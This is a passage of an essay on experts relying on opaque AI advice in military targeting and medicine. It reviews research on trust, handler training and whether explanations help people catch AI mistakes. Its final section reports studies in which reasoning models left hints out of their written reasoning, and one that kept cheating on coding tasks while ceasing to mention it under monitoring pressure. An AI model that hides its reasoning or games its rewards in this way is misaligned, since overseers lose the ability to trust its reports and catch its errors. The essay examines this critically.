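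If the officer can confirm the nomination from imagery, she has independent reasons, and the software's opacity matters little to her justification. She still shouldn't count the nomination and the footage as separate evidence, since the software may have used the same footage and misidentified the same drainpipes as rockets.

If she can't confirm the nomination, the reason matters. If cloud hides the site, she has learned nothing new about the warehouse. But if she has watched it clearly for an hour and seen only trays of bread, she has evidence against the nomination, and she can no longer use the software's overall record to judge how likely this nomination is to be right.

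An army could measure how much confirmation matters. Suppose officers were able to confirm 600 of the 1,000 earlier nominations from imagery, and 590 of those were correct. Of the 400 they couldn't confirm, 340 were correct, or only 85%. Striking all 400 would do more good than harm only if a mistaken strike were less than 340 ÷ 60, or about 5.7, times as bad as a correct one was good. With the ratio of 19 used earlier, the army should reject them. Its reason would be that they were too often wrong, which is an argument from warranted reliance. The strict view would make a practical difference only if it required the officer to reject unconfirmed nominations that were reliable enough to act on, for example if 396 of the 400 were correct.

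### When the software knows more than the expert

The most serious objection is that an expert who must always have independent reasons can't use a system's advice when it detects something she can't. A sepsis alert is most valuable while the patient still looks well. If 30 of every 100 patients flagged at that stage go on to develop sepsis, a doctor who waits for her own evidence of infection may lose all the time the alert gained for those 30.

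Baum and colleagues would want the alert to include the reasons for its warning. This would work if the warning came from a slow rise in the patient's breathing rate that the doctor had overlooked, but not if it came from a pattern across 40 measurements. They admit that a system may have no reasoning process to report, or one that no human could grasp, and suggest giving a simplified account, as people do when they explain themselves. But a simplified account that mentioned two of the 40 measurements might not justify giving antibiotics. The doctor would still be relying mainly on the alert's track record.

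She could also treat the alert as a reason to investigate, much as Koskinen would let scientists use opaque models to suggest hypotheses. She can order blood tests and examine the patient again within the hour, and the officer can ask for another drone flight. This preserves much of the software's advantage when a quick check exists, but otherwise they still have to decide whether to rely on the software.

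Lazar would accept some loss of accuracy. He argues that applying London's preference for accurate but unexplained treatments to power in general would make it hard to object to a wise dictator. He thinks people tolerate unexplained treatments because researchers can test them in trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. A well-tested sepsis alert can meet these conditions, but a targeting system can't meet all of them, because the army's interests differ from those of the people who live beside the warehouse. Even Durán and Jongsma, who defend reliance on opaque systems, don't think a justified belief in an output is enough reason to act on it.

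Another problem with the instruction not to act without independent reasons is that doctors must also justify doing nothing. If the patient dies of sepsis, his family can ask why the doctor ignored an alert with a good record. She could reply that he looked well to her. That is a reason of her own, but a poor one if patients who trigger the alert usually look well at first. Since she is answerable whether she treats him or waits, the argument gives her no reason to prefer waiting.

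The officer has more reason to treat waiting as the default, because a strike kills people who have had no chance to object, and commanders have legal duties to verify targets. But if she waits, and the rockets leave the warehouse before morning and kill soldiers on her own side, their families can ask her why she held the nomination back. She could tell them that cloud hid the building, that she had asked for another flight, and that seven in a hundred such nominations had been wrong.

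## The case for relying on trained human judgement

The officer may have to decide about the warehouse with no explanation from the software and no evidence of her own. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood thinks she can do this responsibly if she has worked with the software long enough to sense when it is likely to be wrong. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that explanations help the engineers who design and repair military systems much more than they help the people who use them in combat.

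For decades, armies have fired missiles that home in on radar signals. Wood points out that the people who fire them need to know when such a missile works and when it doesn't, but not why it picks one target over another. With more complex software, an explanation short enough to read in combat would leave out much of what affected the output, and a full one would take too long to read. He also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality, and give the software to people with only general training because they expect the explanations to make up for the lack of specialist training.

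In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with an advanced combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Wood blames overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, and considers the system's opacity irrelevant. But the case doesn't show that familiarity with the system would have helped, since years of trouble-free use can also make people overconfident.

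### Four parts of trust

People can mean several things when they say they trust a system. Wood separates these meanings using a questionnaire that the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman designed for both people and robots. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) recall that they expected to find two kinds of trust, one in an agent's abilities and one in its morals. They showed participants 62 words, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked which kind each was closer to. The answers formed four groups, which the researchers labelled reliable, capable, sincere and ethical.

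The officer's software is capable if it can identify a weapons store, and reliable if it still does so in fog or in the next province. It could be both and still fail to account for the families living upstairs. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares a system that hits enemy vehicles nearly every time with one that hits fewer because it is designed to hold fire near civilians. The first is more reliable at striking and the second is more ethical, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask which is more trustworthy overall. Trust also depends on the mission. An army at war might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would consider useless or even harmful.

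Wood claims that an opaque system can earn at least three of the four kinds of trust. If it works across a wide range of tests, people can call it capable and reliable. If it consistently holds back when a target is unclear or civilians are at risk, they can call it ethical, though he admits the word is awkward for a machine. Sincerity is doubtful because, although a programmer can make software display signs of it, a handler who knows that the signs are programmed may not be convinced.

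The evidence for exactly four parts is mixed. *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), an experiment with 798 participants, found that their answers fitted two parts better, with reliable and capable in one and sincere and ethical in the other. Malle and Ullman's later version of the questionnaire has five parts. Wood's argument would hold with either two or five, because it mainly depends on the difference between doing a task well and doing it with restraint.

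However, the questionnaire measures how trustworthy people find a system, and they can be wrong. Wood's own grounds for calling a system capable, reliable or ethical are all test results, and reliance based on those would count as warranted whatever we called it. His more distinctive claim is that a person can know something about a system that its test record doesn't contain.

### The handler and the dog

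Armies already work with combat assault dogs, whose minds nobody can inspect. Each dog trains at length with one handler, who learns when it will obey and when it might not. The handler decides when to let the dog off the leash, and Wood holds him responsible for what it does then.

Wood can tell apart at least six kinds of sniffing by his dog, Buddy. One means that Buddy is looking for a place to relieve himself, and another that he knows there is food nearby and hopes to reach it first. When Buddy is after food, Wood has to leash him at once, since some human food is poisonous to dogs. Wood could tell a stranger that the sniffing gets faster and more frantic when there is food, but the stranger wouldn't know what Buddy's other sniffing is like. An animal psychologist might understand dogs much better than Wood does and still be worse at predicting Buddy's behavior.

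Wood wants people to become handlers of opaque systems in the same way, starting while developers are still training the software. The officer would study the training examples, see the software's mistakes and try to provoke more. She might test it on nighttime pictures of bakeries and find that it classifies flour sacks as ammunition. In the field, she would decide whether conditions were right for using it. Afterwards, she would help technicians find the causes of its errors and have a say in any retraining. She wouldn't need to follow its calculations, though Wood accepts that some technical knowledge and good explanations could improve her sense of how it behaves.

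Other writers have compared military AI to child soldiers, who also act unpredictably under someone else's command. Wood rejects this comparison because using child soldiers is a grave wrong in itself, which affects the whole discussion, and because frightened children are less predictable than any system an army could lawfully use. He finds the centaur, the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth, a better comparison. Military writers use it as a model for combining human and machine abilities. But a centaur is a single being, so the comparison obscures how a system may do things its human partner never intended.

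That is a good reason to prefer the dog for autonomous weapons. It matters less for the officer's software, which can't attack anything until people act on its nomination, so the choice between dog and centaur changes little in her case. She can learn from the dog handler to ask whether the system tends to go wrong in conditions like tonight's.

Wood lists several ways software is unlike a dog. A fault in networked software can spread to every machine that runs it, whereas one frightened dog makes only one mistake. Software fails through bad data, programming errors or enemy interference rather than fear or excitement, so a handler has to watch for different signs. People also grow attached to machines, and an army gains little from sending robots into danger if soldiers then risk their lives for them. Wood recounts how one bomb-disposal soldier tearfully asked a repair shop to put his robot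 "Scooby-Doo" back together, and another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

The number of users is a harder problem. Wood would give each system, or each small group of linked systems, a dedicated handler who was present during its training. An army may be able to provide such handlers for a few armed drones, but it could not give that experience to everyone who uses a platform as large as Maven. It could place a few trained handlers in each headquarters and send every nomination through them, but that would mean fewer nominations or longer waits.

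### Judgement as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that even a good handler uses up and has to replenish. A veteran commander may use very little of it on a decision that would exhaust a novice. Fatigue, stress and too much information deplete it, and sometimes the right decision is to rest.

They conclude from this that a commander should not deploy an opaque system by default. She should consider using one when she expects that, without it, she would run out of the judgement she needs for other decisions and couldn't recover in time. Even then, she should first see whether conventional software or her subordinates could take some of the load.

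In their example, an enemy is massing aircraft and ground units but has not attacked or declared war. The commander can handle the current situation, but she sees that she would lose control if the enemy opened a second front or began sabotage behind her lines. Conventional software can't reduce her workload enough, and nobody above or below her has capacity to spare. If either happens and she carries on alone, small lapses will go unnoticed at first and then add up until people die. Her alternative is to hand part of the work to an opaque system. It could sort the surveillance data or launch interceptors whenever preset conditions are met. It could also run the whole process of finding and engaging targets, but only against incoming missiles and drones.

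Setting up any of these takes judgement too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she can make 60 careful decisions in a twelve-hour watch and the present threat requires 45. A second front would add 30, for a total of 75. Automatic interceptors would take over 20 of them, but choosing their limits and monitoring them would require three more. She would then face 75 − 20 + 3 = 58 decisions, just within her capacity. If the system were unfamiliar and required ten decisions instead of three, the total would be 65, and she would still be overloaded.

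Wood and Rebera would bar some people from using opaque systems. A commander can't set sensible limits on a system's use without knowing roughly how it works, what mistakes it makes and how bad they are. If she is only tired or angry, she should wait until she recovers. But if she lacks the honesty or self-knowledge to recognise her own limits, her superior should take the decision away from her.

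They state their default in two ways that don't quite match. They first allow an exception when an opaque system clearly improves outcomes, but later say that people should deploy one only if their judgement would otherwise run out. Under the stricter version, a well-rested doctor would have to ignore a sepsis alert that catches infections she would miss, because her judgement has not run out. The looser version is easier to defend, because a missed infection harms the patient even if the doctor is well rested.

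The rule also depends on the commander noticing that she is near her limit, which gets harder as she approaches it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote in 2009 that monitoring one's own thinking takes effort and suffers when other demanding tasks compete for attention. Wood and Rebera rely on superiors to step in, but in their example the superiors are overloaded as well. She would do better to set the condition in advance, while her workload is light, for instance by ordering that the interceptors switch to automatic as soon as a second front opens.

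Critics might also worry that commanders who delegate will lose their skills. Wood and Rebera answer with a "judgment meter" that runs from 100 to 0. They argue that a commander who hands work to an opaque system should end the day close to zero, and that if she doesn't, she delegated too early. This rule would keep delegation rare, but it would also leave her with almost nothing for an emergency in the last hour of her watch. Commanders normally keep troops in reserve for such emergencies.

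Rare use is also a problem for the handler model. If a commander uses an opaque system only in the worst emergencies, she will be tired and out of practice with it, like a handler working with an unfamiliar dog. Frequent exercises could keep her familiar with the system without relying on it in real operations, but the two proposals work together only if armies fund those exercises.

### When the system changes overnight

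A handler can assume that she is working with the same dog she trained, but a software supplier can replace a model overnight. Wood's 2024 argument assumes systems that don't keep learning in the field. That solves only part of the problem because, as Wood and Rebera note, developers can still retrain them between missions, within months or even weeks.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a doctor who has used a system for a year and learned that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. An update that makes the system more accurate overall can still lead to worse decisions by the doctor if it introduces errors in cases she no longer checks.

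The same could happen to the officer. Suppose the old version makes 70 mistakes in 1,000 nominations, 50 of them about farm buildings. She has learned to look hard at farms and catches 40 of those, so she misses 30 mistakes in total. The new version makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 nominations, 10 about farm buildings and 40 about workshops in town, which she usually accepts. She catches eight of the farm mistakes and none of the others, so she misses 42.

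She may not notice the change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites evidence that telling people about an update helps repair their trust after a failure. But an officer whose trust has recovered may still be looking for mistakes in the wrong places.

Wood's demand that handlers take part in retraining is a partial answer. The officer would know that a new version was coming and could practise on it first, ideally with the cases on which it differs from the old one. But if she needs two weeks to get used to each version and a new one arrives every month, she will have a settled feel for the software only about half the time. An army that wants handlers therefore has to accept fewer updates, even when they would improve the software.

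### What a reliable feel for a system requires

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein admired the quick decisions of fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together, but they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular signs of what is going on, even if the expert can't name them, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

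Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both. Kahneman and Klein report that some could tell a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. They had seen many sick babies and soon found out whether each one developed an infection. A nurse or doctor on a busy ward could learn in the same way which sepsis alerts to doubt, if someone told them what happened to each patient.

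Targeting rarely gives the officer such feedback. If an aircraft destroys the warehouse, soldiers may not reach the rubble for months, and if she rejects the nomination, probably nobody will ever look inside. The feedback she does get may mislead her. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease himself. Similarly, if an army records every building it strikes as a weapons store, its records will seem to confirm its officers' hunches even when they were wrong.

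Kahneman and Klein think intuition can be useful in war, which they compare to poker, where skill improves the odds without guaranteeing any single hand. They also cite a review of professions by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. The officer's job resembles both, so she may be very good at recognising a rocket crate in a photograph and much worse at judging what a closed building is for. Shanteau put doctors and nurses in both groups because they were expert in some of their tasks and not in others.

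Wood could reply that a handler needs a feel for the software and can acquire it before she sees a real target. In training, the instructors know what each building contains and can tell her within seconds whether the software was right. This is the best argument for involving handlers so early, but it holds only for common mistakes. If a fault appears once in 2,000 nominations, a handler who practises on 1,000 has about a 61% chance of never seeing it.

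The officer also needs signs she can perceive. Buddy's owner watches his posture, pace and nose, and someone steering a drone can see it slow down or drift, but the officer sees only a map, a picture and a score of 0.87. If the software tends to fail when there is snow on the roof, she can learn that because she can see the snow, but practice won't teach her to recognise failures caused by faint pixel patterns that people can't perceive. Developers could help by showing more of the system's behaviour, such as how much the score changed with each new image.

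### Checking a gut feeling

After a mistaken strike, an investigator will ask the officer why she let the nomination through. "It felt right" is a poor answer, even from an honest and experienced handler. Kahneman learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. The feeling was just as strong after he saw those results. He and Klein conclude that people cannot tell a sound intuition from an unsound one by how it feels.

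Wood and Rebera treat intuition as one safeguard among several. They borrow the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which every layer of protection has holes and the aim is to keep the holes from lining up. If the officer's instinct departs sharply from the rules, she has reason to think again, and an explanation from the software can also prompt her to reconsider. But a rule can check her judgement only where it applies clearly to the case. The rules might require her to hold back if there is a school next door, but she can't use them to work out whether this warehouse is one of the seven in a hundred that the software gets wrong.

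People can examine intuition more closely than the phrase "gut feeling" suggests. Researchers questioned the nurses about particular babies and eventually worked out which signs they were using, including some not yet in the medical literature. They then built a course to teach new nurses to recognise those signs. An army could interview its best handlers in the same way, and if a hunch turned out to depend on snow, it would add that to the manual.

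It could also test the hunches directly. Suppose the officer reviews 1,000 past nominations whose outcomes she doesn't know, 70 of them wrong, and marks the 100 that make her uneasy. If those 100 include 50 of the mistakes, 880 of the 900 nominations she accepted were right. Her feel for the software would have raised accuracy from 93% to about 98%, above the 95% that a strike required in the earlier calculation. She would also have rejected 50 correct nominations, and she would have to repeat the test after every update, but she could show the investigator the result. If the 100 she marked included only seven of the mistakes, she would have done no better than chance, and the nominations she accepted would still be right only 93% of the time, however long she had worked with the software.

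## Do explanations help experts catch the AI's mistakes?

An army could use the same blind test to find out whether explanations help officers catch the software's mistakes. One group would review the 1,000 past nominations with only the scores, a second group would also see the software's reasons, and the army would compare how many of the 70 mistakes each group caught. Researchers have run many similar experiments, mostly with doctors or with volunteers solving puzzles.

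### Two rates and a formula

Suppose the AI is right in a share p of cases. After seeing its advice, the expert decides correctly in a share a of those cases, and in a share r of the cases where the AI is wrong. The joint accuracy of the expert and the AI is then

p × a + (1 − p) × r.

Appropriate reliance requires an expert both to accept most of the AI's correct answers (at rate a) and to correct most of its mistakes (at rate r). If the AI's accuracy, p, is 0.9, a is 0.95 and r is 0.3, joint accuracy is 0.855 + 0.03 = 0.885. The expert corrects 30% of the AI's mistakes but is still less accurate than the AI alone, because she also overrules 5% of its correct answers, which are far more numerous. To beat the AI, she would need an r above p(1 − a) / (1 − p), which is 0.45 in this case.

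Improving on the AI's accuracy gets harder as the AI gets better. If the AI is right 99% of the time and an expert still accepts only 95% of its correct recommendations, catching every mistake would bring their joint accuracy to only 95.05%. An explanation can also lead experts to reject correct recommendations, which can cancel the benefit of catching more mistakes. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an explanation that raises the share of mistakes caught by nine percentage points leaves joint accuracy unchanged if it lowers the share of correct recommendations accepted by one point.

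Joint accuracy counts all errors equally, so it can hide a real improvement. In the blind test, the officer rejected 50 of the 70 wrong nominations, so her r was about 0.71. She also rejected 50 of the 930 correct ones, so her a was about 0.95. Her joint accuracy was 0.93, the same as the software's. But if a mistaken strike is far worse than a missed one, she made the software much safer to use by catching most of the wrong nominations. An army therefore needs to know a and r separately. Medical researchers often don't report them. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that researchers measured clinicians' overall performance much more often than clinicians' agreement with the recommendations.

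### How often experts catch wrong advice

Experts can miss most of an AI's mistakes even when they would have got the same cases right alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was correct. The most experienced rated 45.5% correctly, compared with 82.3%. So r was about 0.2 for the least experienced radiologists and more than twice that for the most experienced, though still below 0.5.

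Training physicians in AI's weaknesses doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, r was roughly 0.6. That is better than the radiologists' result, but the physicians could ignore the AI altogether, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of them consulted it.

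These results set a baseline for explanations. They also show why comparing doctors who have an explained AI with doctors who have no AI proves little about explanations, since a bare recommendation might have helped just as much. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, for example, people reading X-rays saw both a heatmap and the AI's yes-or-no answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). These figures don't separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the answer.

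### The early experiments on explanations

By 2024 the evidence was discouraging. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right, which raises a and lowers r. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased model. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

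Experiments published in 2024 had conflicting results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* compared advice alone with advice plus the important features, similar examples, or both, and found no evidence that any of these explanations improved reliance. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* tested factory workers looking for defective electronics and radiologists looking for lung lesions. Those who received a heatmap along with the AI's score performed better than those who received only the score.

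Most of this research used explanations that highlight features or parts of an image. More recent studies have increasingly tested language models, which can write out an argument for their answer, and some have found larger gains.

### Radiologists with step-by-step reasons

The best recent experiment with professionals comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists, who averaged almost 14 years' experience, 20 real cases each, with a scan and a short history for every case. The radiologists typed in their own diagnoses. One group worked without AI, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

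Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists identify the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice don't support this explanation. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses. Those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation followed between 25.0% and 30.6%, depending on whether that explanation was correct. The step-by-step reasons hardly changed how often radiologists rejected bad advice. When the model was right, radiologists who saw these reasons usually agreed with it, following 90.8% of correct diagnoses when the reasons were sound and 94.0% when they contained errors. If they had been judging the model by its reasons, they should have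 agreed less often when the reasons were faulty, although a radiologist who recognises a disease on the scan may not need to read them.

The model also diagnosed more cases correctly when Spitzer and colleagues asked it for step-by-step reasons. It got 16 of the 20 right, against 15 for the bare output, which probably accounts for part of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step reasons still had an advantage in a statistical analysis that adjusted for whether the output was correct. But they had no significant effect on the cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or equally wrong. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

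The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though it resembles the way doctors normally reason. Radiologists who saw it followed 63.3% to 80.0% of the wrong first suggestions. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop looking for other possibilities because a list of five looks complete. An officer might react the same way to software that listed five uses for the warehouse and left out "bakery".

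### When the source seems to agree

An AI can also support its answer by citing sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. First, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

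The counts in the paper also give p, a and r. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so p was 0.875. The physicians ended up right in 577 of those 644, which makes a about 0.90, and in 31 of the other 92, which makes r about 0.34. To match CORA's accuracy, they would have had to be right in 67 of those 92. The physicians gained a great deal from CORA but would have scored higher by copying it. In 44 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong, the physicians had also started with a wrong answer, and they ended up right in none of them.

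The citations were useful evidence of whether CORA was right. It was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. Physicians who started out wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34.0% if they didn't.

But the same habit misled them when CORA was wrong. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA's mistake, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. Questions on which a source can seem to support the wrong answer may be harder, so physicians may have been less sure from the start. Still, *AI Consilium* cites a similar finding by Umerenkov and colleagues that written explanations made physicians agree more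 with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained some substantial errors.

### Reasons that the reader can check

Whether an explanation raises r seems to depend on how easily the reader can check it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran similar experiments with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern, and with logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. In both, they chose the problems so that the AI was right on six out of ten, and randomly assigned 20 people to each kind of support.

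The logic questions gave these results:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right when the AI was right (a) | Right when the AI was wrong (r) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Reasons written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Reasons written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's reasons raised both rates, and only the group that saw them beat the AI's own 60%. This is the clearest evidence so far that written explanations can work as their supporters hope, though people in that group still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

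With the visual puzzles, people who saw the language model's explanations had an r of only 16.2%, the lowest of any group, while people who saw probabilities reached 37.5%. With so few people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 people answered first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

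The contrast probably arises because a logic question contains everything needed to test an argument about it. A careful reader can spot in seconds whether an explanation relies on a premise that isn't in the question. In a visual puzzle, checking a claim about how the shapes change from panel to panel takes about as much work as solving the puzzle. In the warehouse case, clear footage lets the officer check the AI's explanation much as a reader checks an argument against a logic question. When cloud hides the site, checking is harder than in the visual puzzle.

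An AI's reasons can also draw attention away from what the reader already knows. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran an experiment with 752 people to see how well they used relevant knowledge that the AI lacked. Showing the AI's reasoning made people agree with it more and use their own knowledge less, whether the reasoning was brief or long. If the officer has heard that a bakery rents the warehouse, a fluent paragraph about lorries and roof shapes could lead her to give the lease too little weight. The software's reasons would then do the most harm when the reviewer knows something important that the software doesn't.

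### The harpoon

An explanation works best when it leads an expert to something she can see for herself. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, contains a good example. In its invented scenario, a submarine is on a surveillance mission, and software classifies the vessels around it from periscope images. The software can't classify one of them as military or civilian, and warns the officer on watch.

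The white paper shows how existing software handles a real photograph of such a vessel. A classifier scored "training ship", which the white paper treats as a fairly civilian label, at 28% and "patrol boat" at 20%. A method called RISE explains these scores by repeatedly hiding random parts of the image and recording how each label's score changes. If hiding a part lowers a score, that part must have contributed to it. The resulting heatmap for "patrol boat", the military label, is brightest at the front of the boat.

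In the scenario, the officer zooms in on that spot and recognises a whaling harpoon. The vessel is a fishing boat, but it is still heading towards the submarine, so the officer orders a dive to avoid a collision instead of preparing for an attack.

Defenders of post-hoc explanations point out that the heatmap only has to direct the officer to the right few pixels, not give a complete account of the classifier. The officer then has independent reasons for the conclusion, because anyone who knows what a harpoon looks like can confirm it without the software.

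But HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB chose the photograph to illustrate their argument, and they tested no officers. Their software also displayed that its classification was uncertain. If it had given "patrol boat" a score of 95%, a busy officer would have had no warning and could have taken a bright patch on the bow for a gun and felt reassured. A closer look at the same heatmap could still have exposed the mistake.

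### How heatmaps do with clinicians

Tests with medical images suggest that clinicians seldom get as much from a heatmap as the officer did. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap was added to the prediction. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In the only real-time trial, 45 emergency physicians had an accurate AI with heatmaps in their ordinary work and did not change their diagnoses.

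The overall results look much better. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it, and 23 of the 34 that measured decisions found an improvement. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the AI's mistakes, for example by including misclassified cases. Two of those found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberate misclassifications. In the other, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think, and one of them presented arguments for opposing answers, as in a court case.

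Higher trust is not a sign of success if it rises equally for right and wrong advice. Most of the studies were also small, with about two-thirds involving ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study in which explanations helped. Clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations, and those who also saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. Across the medical studies in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, however, whether the AI was right and what clinicians thought of AI beforehand had more consistent effects than whether explanations were provided.

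The evidence is thin partly because people who invent explanation methods rarely test them with users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested a test with people, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included one. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it must have missed papers that mention their experiments only in the main text. But even if the true number were ten times as high, 93% would have no test with people. Some of the tests merely asked people whether they thought the method was explainable. A supplier may therefore truthfully tell an army that its heatmaps are "state of the art" without knowing whether they have ever helped anyone.

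### Whether written reasons match the process

All of these experiments measure whether explanations help people decide. They don't show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the answer. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose software explains a loan refusal by citing "employment stability", which the model doesn't use. A bank could also truthfully tell a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and ten more years in her job, but leave out that she would also have got it if she were a man.

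Language models make this harder to notice because they can write a convincing case for almost anything. They produce text in order, so reasons written after an answer can't have helped to produce it, though they may describe considerations that did. In an example from Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 names the disease in its first sentence and then lists the findings supposedly behind the diagnosis. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so that reasoning could have influenced the result.

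Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer by changing the prompt and checking whether the change appears in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only about 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

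Those models are now old. Training can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure from these penalties, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. They therefore advise developers against applying such pressure to a model's written reasoning.

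An army could cause the same problem without noticing. Suppose a supplier asks officers to rate the software's reasons and trains the model to write the kind they like. The officers prefer reasons about vehicles and guards, and dislike hearing that a building resembles those on an old list of strikes. The model could learn to leave out the list while still relying on it. The officers would then give the reasons higher ratings but learn less from them about what the model relied on.

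Unfaithful reasons can still point the officer to something worth checking, but she can't tell from reading them what the software relied on. To find out whether lorries after midnight affected a score, engineers have to delete them from the record, rerun the software and see whether the score falls. They have to do this for enough cases before the software reaches her headquarters.

Incorrect explanations do harm of their own. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes experiments in which people classified images less accurately when researchers deliberately gave them incorrect explanations, particularly if they were not experts. In an experiment on recognising architectural styles, people who had received incorrect written explanations also did worse afterwards without the AI, so they had apparently learned something false from it.

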